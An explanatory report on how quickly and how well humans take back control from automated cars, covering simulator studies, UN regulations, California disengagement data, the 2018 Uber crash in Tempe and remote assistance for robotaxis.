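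Age made no consistent difference to how quickly drivers took back control, even though some experiments compared groups averaging around 20 and 70 years old. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may drive more cautiously and become less absorbed in other tasks. The later review by Liang and colleagues includes one experiment in which older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, and another with no significant difference.

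### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Drivers who are given more time to take back control take longer to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this with psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction, originally about ordinary braking, between how quickly a driver can act and how quickly the driver has reason to act. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust their posture before taking the wheel, so a long takeover time can reflect care as well as slowness.

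An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. The last column of the table adds an illustration. It assumes a car that keeps travelling at 100 km/h until the driver acts and must then stop before a stationary obstacle. The steady braking it needs is

a = v / (2 × time left)

where v is the speed and the time left is the time budget minus the takeover time.

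| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left | Braking needed to stop from 100 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 7.1 m/s² |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 3.5 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take back control took almost two seconds longer to act than those given three, which still left them about two more seconds for the manoeuvre. Those given three seconds would have to brake more than twice as hard, at 7.5 m/s². That is an emergency stop, and a car close behind may not be able to brake as hard.

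Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which volunteers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered sharply. A hurried driver may also swerve into a lane without checking whether it is free. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average takeover time as a design goal. They prefer longer-range sensors, which would allow the car to request a takeover earlier.

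### How much time is enough

Like reactor crews' times, takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a few people far slower than the rest, according to Liang and colleagues' review. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also tend to have a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver is likely to make very late takeovers more common too.

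The older drivers who averaged 4.33 seconds had been reading, and their times had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If individual times followed a right-skewed, log-normal curve, about 8% of such drivers would need more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. These figures probably overstate how many would miss a real deadline, because the situation was not urgent and some drivers would have hurried if it had been. But they leave out drivers who have fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may be the ones that cause accidents. They also say their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

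Researchers who have tested different time budgets recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. For ten of these studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the recommended budget. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, which left 6.00 seconds for the manoeuvre. On these figures, a driver needs more than twice as long after the first input as before it. But some researchers based their recommendations on safe driving, and others on what drivers preferred.

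Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps until drivers have enough, after which outcomes slowly get worse. The hypothesis describes only the general shape of the curve, and they call for experiments to measure it.

There is much more support for the claim that outcomes improve as the time budget grows than for the claim that they worsen when it gets too long. Liang and colleagues' measure of outcome combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to level off at long budgets while the driver's experience gets worse. The main safety argument against a very early request is that drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. But older people in one experiment preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one. The right length also depends on speed.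 Another group of researchers judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

### Seven seconds in busy traffic

The same three researchers tested a fixed seven-second budget in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025). Fifty-seven people sat in a simulator at Delft University of Technology while the car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. They watched a moving blue box and pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one, which in the hardest version meant remembering where it had been two steps before. When the car was seven seconds, or 194 m, from a collision scene, they heard three beeps and received a message to take over. They then had to pull out, pass the scene and return to their lane. Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre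 and three levels of the memory task.

Nobody crashed. The researchers compared the conditions with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which gives a larger value, H, when the groups differ more. With three groups, an H above about 6 is significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Denser traffic | Harder memory task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest time to collision | Shorter (H = 31.3) | Shorter (H = 18.3) |
| Hardest braking | Harder (H = 156.0) | No significant effect |
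| Largest steering angle | Larger (H = 24.3) | No significant effect |
| Satisfaction with own performance | Lower (H = 40.4) | Lower (H = 6.6) |
| Worry about an accident | Higher (H = 50.5) | Higher (H = 11.1) |
| Feeling of having enough time | Lower (H = 21.2) | No significant effect |

Traffic affected every measure, braking most. A driver who can't move into the next lane has to brake and wait for a gap. Drivers with a harder memory task came closer to a collision and worried more, but they did not ask for more time, so a driver's own sense of having enough time is unreliable. The statistical test treats nine takeovers by one person as if they came from nine people, which makes the smaller values of H less certain than the larger ones.

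Liang and colleagues also examined how much of the seven seconds remained after the driver's first input. Drivers with five or six seconds left braked more gently, steered less sharply and were more satisfied than drivers with little time left. The researchers conclude that a margin of five to six seconds is best. But the drivers with that margin were those who had taken over within one or two seconds, and they may have been more skilful or alert, or have had an easier situation. To find out whether slow drivers would do better with more time, researchers would have to vary the total time available.

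### From the first input to steady driving

In the Delft experiment, Liang and colleagues also measured how long drivers took from their first input to the controls until they had finished braking, begun to accelerate again or completed the lane change. Drivers who needed longer for this stage braked and steered more sharply and felt less satisfied. Drivers who finished it in under a second also did poorly, probably because they rushed.

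The researchers found no significant link between takeover time and the length of this later stage (p = 0.07), though the result is close enough to the usual threshold that a link may exist. Even so, it suggests that a driver who reaches the wheel quickly does not necessarily have the car under control any sooner.

The recording ended with the lane change, so the experiment did not measure how long drivers took to settle into steady driving. Other simulator studies that Liang and colleagues cite suggest that driving can suffer even when the takeover succeeds. In one that gave drivers five seconds to take over, tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing. In another, denser traffic made the car's path less stable, whether drivers had seven seconds or ten.

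After each takeover, the Delft volunteers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Their answers followed a nearly straight line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took two seconds to respond wanted a time budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who took four seconds wanted about 9.6. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin of 6.35 seconds for predictions up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds for longer ones. The average error against drivers' preferred budgets was 13% smaller with this rule than with a fixed seven seconds, but they have not yet tested it with people driving. Because the margin drops after three seconds, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4.

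### What the simulator leaves out

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator know that a collision will not hurt them, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a road, which would make the measured times too long. Reports from road tests give shorter averages, but those averages come from test drivers, who were already supposed to be watching the road.

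Other features of the experiments make the measured times too short. Volunteers know that a takeover will come, and most studies tested the same people under several conditions. The Delft volunteers practised for ten minutes, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. People who own such a car might go weeks without a request and then receive one after an hour of watching films. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so the averages probably understate how long a driver who is out of practice would take.

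The averages also leave out people who never responded. If 19 volunteers take three seconds each and the twentieth does nothing before the simulated crash, the researchers can report an average of three seconds. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover, which would let others study the slow ones. They trust the direction of the effects, such as the delay from holding a phone, more than the exact number of seconds.

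### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It first took effect in January 2021, and a UN treaty record lists 57 parties. The requirements below are from the January 2023 version. According to the Council of the EU, the regulation was among nearly a hundred that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026.

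The regulation requires the car to request a takeover early enough to leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, but doesn't specify how long that is. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and the car must switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in displays. If the driver hasn't responded after four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on.

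The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait for the driver to respond, but the road may not stay clear that long. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must request the takeover early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, travels about 520 m before stopping, so it would have to make the request at least that far ahead.

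For an unexpected event, such as a load that has fallen from a truck, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. If it detects the load 150 m ahead at 130 km/h, it would reach it in 4.2 seconds, and a driver with the average takeover time would have about 1.4 seconds left to act. The car could stop in about 130 m by braking at 5 m/s². The regulation requires the car to handle such situations, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary, and allows it to delay handing over control until the danger has passed. The car may also weaken or suppress driver input that would cause a collision. The regulation therefore relies more on the car than on the driver in a sudden emergency. In most simulator experiments, by contrast, a driver who responds too late crashes.

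For slower events, ten seconds compares well with the experimental results. It is almost four times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection, and by the Delft formula it would satisfy drivers who take up to about 4.5 seconds to respond. Mercedes-Benz also gives drivers ten seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. Some drivers will need longer, and for them the outcome depends on where the car stops. A car that can change lanes by itself may reach the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, where other traffic may hit it.

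The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is asleep or absent. If the car has not detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after a check could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the car requests a takeover, and for at least 10 more before it begins to stop. The car keeps driving itself during that time, so the delay matters mainly if something else goes wrong.

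Switching off the built-in displays does not stop the driver from using a handheld phone, which was one of the largest sources of delay in the experiments. The regulation leaves such behaviour to traffic law. A severe failure can also remove the ten seconds. If an essential part such as an electronic control unit fails, the car may begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows that it may no longer meet the other requirements.

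In June 2026 the forum approved Regulation No. 185, a broader UN regulation for automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes the package as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

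The new rules set fewer strict tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show, in a documented safety case, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The software company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that a system that depends on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. A manufacturer would then need to show that the people who drive its vehicles can take over in the time it gives them, and averages from practised volunteers would be weak evidence of this.

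Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tightening the text in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. If there was not enough time for a handover, the car would have to bring itself to a safer state instead of attempting one. It would have to do the same if the person was not properly engaged when the available time ran out. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, so a first touch of the wheel would no longer be enough to complete the handover. The car could also take control back if the driver was not handling it safely.

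## Test drivers in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a trained safety driver behind the wheel to intervene when the automation errs. Unlike most simulator volunteers, safety drivers are supposed to watch the road all the time, so their response times should be among the shortest for people supervising a car.

### California's disengagement reports

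California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its roads to report its disengagements each year. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving because the technology has failed or the driver needs to take control for safety. The first reports covered fall 2014 to November 2015. Google, whose car project later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. In 272 the technology failed, and in the other 69 the driver chose to take over, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Self-driving cars aren't ready yet* (2016).

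The early reports also had to state how long drivers took to resume control, measured from when the car alerted the driver to a failure until the driver "assumed manual control". *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (Dinges and Durisek, 2019) compares these times with ordinary brake reaction times, which average 1.13 seconds for car drivers and 0.60 seconds for motorcyclists. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), only the reports from 2015 to 2017 contain such times, and researchers have calculated averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds from them.

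The figure of 0.83 seconds comes from Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Several companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than 1 second", so the analysis relied on the exact times from Google and Mercedes-Benz. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Mercedes-Benz's averaged 0.84 seconds over 487 failures, with a wider standard deviation of 0.90. If the times follow the same kind of right-skewed, log-normal curve as before, this wider spread means that about 3% of Mercedes-Benz's responses took longer than three seconds, compared with about 0.6% of Google's.

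Liang and colleagues cite a larger analysis of 1,143 takeovers, in which the average takeover times of four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds found across simulator studies. But the slowest manufacturer's drivers took longer on average than drivers in the simulator studies, so being a safety driver does not guarantee a fast response.

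### Why safety drivers respond faster

Watching the road explains part of the difference. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favaro, Eurich and colleagues recruited 40 ordinary drivers for a simulator and told them to monitor the road and expect a possible takeover request. The drivers had no other task. The automation switched off just before a bend, at either 55 or 65 mph, with a sound and a warning icon. Among the 36 who finished, the most common time to the first deliberate steering movement was about 1.3 seconds. In the California data, the most common time on city streets was 0.37 seconds.

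Practice probably explains some of the remaining difference. Three-quarters of the reaction times in the 0.83-second average came from Mercedes-Benz, whose cars disengaged every mile or two. Simulator volunteers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and the Mercedes-Benz drivers had hundreds of takeovers. Dixit and colleagues add that the companies trained their drivers and told them to take control whenever they felt it necessary.

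The companies may also have stopped timing at different points. Favaro and colleagues note that the California rule did not specify whether steering, braking or accelerating counted as taking control. In their own experiment, the most common time to first use was 4.3 seconds for the accelerator and 5.1 seconds for the brake. The same takeover could count as a response of one second or five, depending on which action was timed. A company that stopped timing when the driver touched the wheel would record shorter times than laboratories that wait for the wheel to turn by 2 degrees.

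A fast first input is also weak evidence that the driver has control of the car. In the simulator, 69% of the takeovers ended with the car straying out of its lane, although all but one of the drivers described their takeover as successful. Most drivers accelerated before they braked, and about a third of those later remembered braking.

Takeovers that drivers initiated themselves have no response time, because no alert preceded them, so they cannot have lowered the average response time. But leaving them out excludes some of the most dangerous events. Google simulated what would have happened without its drivers' 69 interventions and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. Those 13 are also the best evidence in the reports that human override works, though they rest on the company's own simulation.

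Many more takeovers went unreported. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only cases where its simulation showed that the car would have done something unsafe.

The reaction times also leave out failures that the software did not detect. If a car misjudges a pedestrian and gives no alert, no time is recorded. Simulator volunteers were also timed from an alert, so this does not explain why safety drivers reacted faster. But it makes both sets of figures too short as estimates of override time, which includes the time taken to notice the problem.

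### A takeover that did not prevent a collision

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a crash at an intersection in Mountain View, California. A pedestrian began to cross in front of a Waymo prototype, which planned to yield but did not stop. The safety driver took control as a precaution. A car ahead was also yielding, and a vehicle behind in the next lane was changing lanes. The driver could do little except brake, and the vehicle behind rear-ended the prototype.

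The safety driver did their job, and the pedestrian was not hit. By law, the other motorist caused the collision, but Banerjee and colleagues hold the automation partly responsible because its late decision left the driver with few options. They infer this from written accident reports, without a second-by-second record, so it is hard to say how much earlier the driver would have had to act.

There were other cases like this. Dixit and colleagues list twelve crashes involving test cars in California up to February 2016. In three of them, the driver had switched to manual control moments before the crash. Measured by average response time, a takeover like this would count as a success if the driver was quick.

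### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below is from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances assume a steady 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s.

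| Time before impact | Distance at 45 mph | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 s | 121 m | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 s | 113 m | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | 78 m | The car leaves a curve as she enters the lane next to it |
| 2.6 s | 52 m | The system classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | The system classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her |
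| 1.2 s | 24 m | The system calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes |
| About 1 s | 20 m | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 s | 0.4 m | The driver begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The true distances were slightly shorter than those in the table because the car was travelling at just under 45 mph and had begun to slow for a turn.

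The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded her earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

### A design that left the braking to the driver

Uber had programmed the system to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the pause began.

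If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm therefore sounded when the car was about 4 m from the pedestrian.

Even without the pause, the car would have lost less than 10 mph by the time it reached her, because it would have started braking only 1.2 seconds before the impact and its braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³. Uber later dropped the pause and raised that limit to 20 m/s³.

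The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre tested the same model on a track, where it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

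### Whether a driver could have stopped in time

The time a driver has to respond depends on when the first cue appears. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, with no margin, the car can stop before the point of impact if

response time < t − v/(2a)

where t is the time to impact at constant speed when the cue appears. Police found that the SUV could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road, so at 45 mph the second term is 1.1 seconds.

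| First cue | Time before impact | Longest response that still stops the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar detects the pedestrian | 5.6 s | 4.5 s |
| The car leaves the curve | 3.9 s | 2.8 s |
| Volvo's collision warning, if it had been on | 2.5 s | 1.4 s |
| The pedestrian becomes visible on the car's video | 2.0 s | 0.9 s |
| The system calculates that a collision is imminent | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |

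The NTSB was more cautious. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 1.9 seconds to react from the end of the curve, or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection, but doubted that anyone would have noticed the pedestrian while still in the curve. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least reduce the impact. Road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a reaction, which is between the NTSB's 1.9 seconds and the 2.8 seconds in the table, so a typical driver would probably have stopped in time, but a slow one might not have.

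This conclusion depends on how well a driver could see her. It was dark, she wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. On the car's video she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which would leave 0.9 seconds to respond. However, NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that the streetlights made the road much easier to see than it is in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the SUV could see a stand-in from 194 m away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test doesn't show how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

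A driver whose first cue came 1.2 seconds before the impact had almost no chance of stopping. If the system had sounded its alarm at that moment and the driver had braked fully 0.83 seconds later, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 37 mph, only 2 mph slower than it did. The driver in Tempe might well have taken longer. Earlier on the same trip, she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. If she had taken that long again, even Volvo's warning would have come too late for her to stop.

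Late alerts also distort California's measure. The driver in Tempe began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alarm because she had already looked up. California's definition would count that as a response more than four times as fast as the average.

### The dispute over blame

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds.

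Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. It said that the tablet had made the second job simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB objected that the remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside them to notice a hazard or remind them of their job.

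Uber also had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. It listed Uber's weak supervision, poor risk assessment and failure to deal with driver complacency as contributing causes.

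The driver's phone use and Uber's decisions both contributed to the death. She broke a rule she knew, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. But Uber had caught other drivers using their phones, and it still relied on the driver's attention as the main protection in an emergency. It is less certain that a second person in the car would have prevented the crash, since that person's main job was to record events on a laptop. They might have been more likely to discourage the driver from watching television than to spot the pedestrian.

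### Complacency

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, and it gets worse when the system rarely fails. The NTSB considered the driver's long distraction a typical effect of it. Drivers are more likely to stream a television show if they expect nothing to happen, even if streaming is a deliberate choice and not a lapse of attention. This driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

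The California data weakly support a gradual version of the same effect. Dixit and colleagues found that response times rose as a company's cars covered more miles, with a correlation of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. Banerjee and colleagues found similar correlations over a longer period. Correlations this small explain less than 4% of the variation in response times. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi looked for effects of trust and experience in California tests from 2014 to 2017 and found no significant correlation for either company.

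A response-time correlation would in any case miss drivers who stop watching between alerts, which is the more serious problem. All of these times come from drivers who had just received an alert, and an alert can bring back a driver whose attention has wandered. By the end of the first reporting period, Google's cars had only about one reported disengagement every 5,500 miles, so an inattentive driver might never show up in the data.

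### Monitoring the monitor

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and it sent a report to a supervisor. If a chime had sounded in Tempe after the driver had looked away for three seconds, it would have come about three seconds before the impact and left her 1.9 seconds to respond. A chime would probably have sounded well before that, because she had looked down seven times for at least three seconds each in the three minutes before the crash.

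Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With full braking, this shortens the stopping distance from about 22 m to 7 m. A driver who learns of a pedestrian 24 m ahead has about 1.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.1. Unlike the chime, which works only if the driver reacts to it, the lower speed helps even when the driver is slow to respond.

The monitor's seat also determines which controls they can reach. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors rode in the front passenger seat, where they could not reach the pedals. In UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, simulator drivers had a 6% chance of a collision with timely warnings and up to 52% without them, but those drivers could steer and brake. A monitor in the passenger seat has to rely on a command that stops the car. In Tempe, a hard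 stop would have been enough if someone had ordered it early. In Mountain View, the safety driver could reach every control and braked, but the vehicle behind still hit the car.

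## Remote staff who help robotaxis

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can get human help only from staff who connect to it over a wireless network, sometimes from another continent. These staff have no pedals, and at most companies they cannot drive the car.

### Driving a car or advising it

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a car while watching video from its cameras. A remote assistant only gives the car information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the car's software does the driving. In February 2026, U.S. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether their remote staff drive or only advise. Six replied that their staff only advise, while Tesla also lets its staff drive.

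One reason for avoiding remote driving is security. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that nobody, whether staff or intruder, can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator of Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo cites latency, writing in its own letter to Markey that remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than advice is.

The boundary between helping a car and driving it is less clear in practice. Tesla wrote to Markey that its staff can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can take over, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. This avoids waiting for someone to come and recover the car. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has used it only in training.

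Remote assistants do not supervise the cars either. Waymo's do not watch them, and Tesla's can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request. If a car misjudges a situation without registering any uncertainty, it sends no request, so the assistant does not learn of the problem. Only a passenger could then notice the error and call for help.

### Network delay and human delay

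The latency figures below come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The last column adds the distance a car covers at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) while one message travels to the assistant and another comes back. The calculation assumes the same delay in both directions, except for Motional.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance at 30 mph during a typical round trip |
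| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, U.S. centres | 150 ms | None reported | 4.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | None reported | 6.7 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 2.7–3.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | None reported | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None reported | 5.4 m |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given | – |

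Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages may take longer. Markey's office argues that the company's higher latency abroad shows the risk of using distant staff. Waymo replies that the network route matters more than distance, since its two U.S. centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart.

The dispute concerns a small part of the total delay. Markey also asked how long a person takes to start working on a request, and most companies gave no figure. Waymo said the whole exchange, including the assistant's time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 67 m before it receives the advice. Replacing an assistant in the Philippines with one in the United States would shorten that distance by less than 3 m.

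A remote driver who is already watching the road would respond sooner, but most of the delay would still be human reaction time. The car would travel 21 m in the 1.6 seconds that ordinary drivers take to react in good visibility, and Waymo's U.S. latency would add 4 m. A bad connection would add more, 13 m if May Mobility's worst-case latency applied in both directions.

### Why delay makes remote driving hard

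Delay impairs steering more than a single decision to brake, because steering requires continual corrections. Herrmann estimated that a person parking a car by hand makes a correction every 100 to 500 ms. With a round-trip delay of 300 ms, a remote driver may make two or three corrections before seeing the effect of the first, and so may steer too far.

Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office does not specify whether that figure is one-way or round-trip, which matters because Waymo's U.S. latency is 150 ms one way and about 300 ms round trip. One paper is also weak evidence for a limit, and the office says that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

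Tesla's speed cap limits how far a car travels during a network delay. In 300 ms, a car travels 4 m at 30 mph but only 1.3 m at 10 mph.

### How cars handle advice and lost connections

The companies that only advise their cars rely on the car's software to check the advice. In its letter, Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system also blocks commands that have expired. Late advice is therefore less dangerous than a late steering command. According to Waymo, its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers.

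If the link fails, the car is supposed to reach a fallback state without help. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's make a controlled stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road safely by itself, but it may not be able to if it needed advice because the situation was dangerous.

Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions, and a crash in Santa Monica, California, illustrates why. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that a child ran into the road from between two vehicles and that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She was able to walk to the kerb. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. If someone watching the camera feed had tried to brake the car remotely, it would have travelled about 14 m before it began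 to brake, assuming a reaction time of 1.6 seconds and Waymo's U.S. latency.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a Waymo car did not reject bad advice, though Waymo claims its cars can. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

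Neither high latency nor the lack of a U.S. driver's licence, the two explanations Markey's office asks about, seems likely to have caused the assistant's wrong answer. The assistant worked at a U.S. centre, whereas Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences concerns its staff in the Philippines. The car and the bus were standing still, so a picture a few hundred milliseconds old should have shown the same signals. The assistant also had a working connection and enough time.

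The car's ability to reject advice was of little use here. It can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, it requested advice because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. If it had kept waiting, it would have complied with the law. Five vehicles without a remote assistant also passed the bus, so remote staff were not alone in making this mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

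Other Waymo cars have passed school buses. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had completed in November. But most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

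### When many cars ask at once

Fast connections and correct answers are of little use if all the assistants are busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The 70 include the team that deals with collisions. This ratio can work well on a normal day, when each request takes seconds and few cars need help at once. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate the usual workload.

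Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to. That lowers the average workload but does not prevent a surge when something confuses many cars at once. Suppose 400 cars request help at the same moment, all 70 assistants are free and each answer takes 20 seconds. The last car gets its answer after two minutes. If only half the assistants are available, it waits four minutes. It may then reach another confusing junction and need help again.

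Poor handling of the queue can make the delays worse. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis block others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. A system that treats every car separately might not account for that order. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary, which limits requests before a queue builds up.

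### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic.

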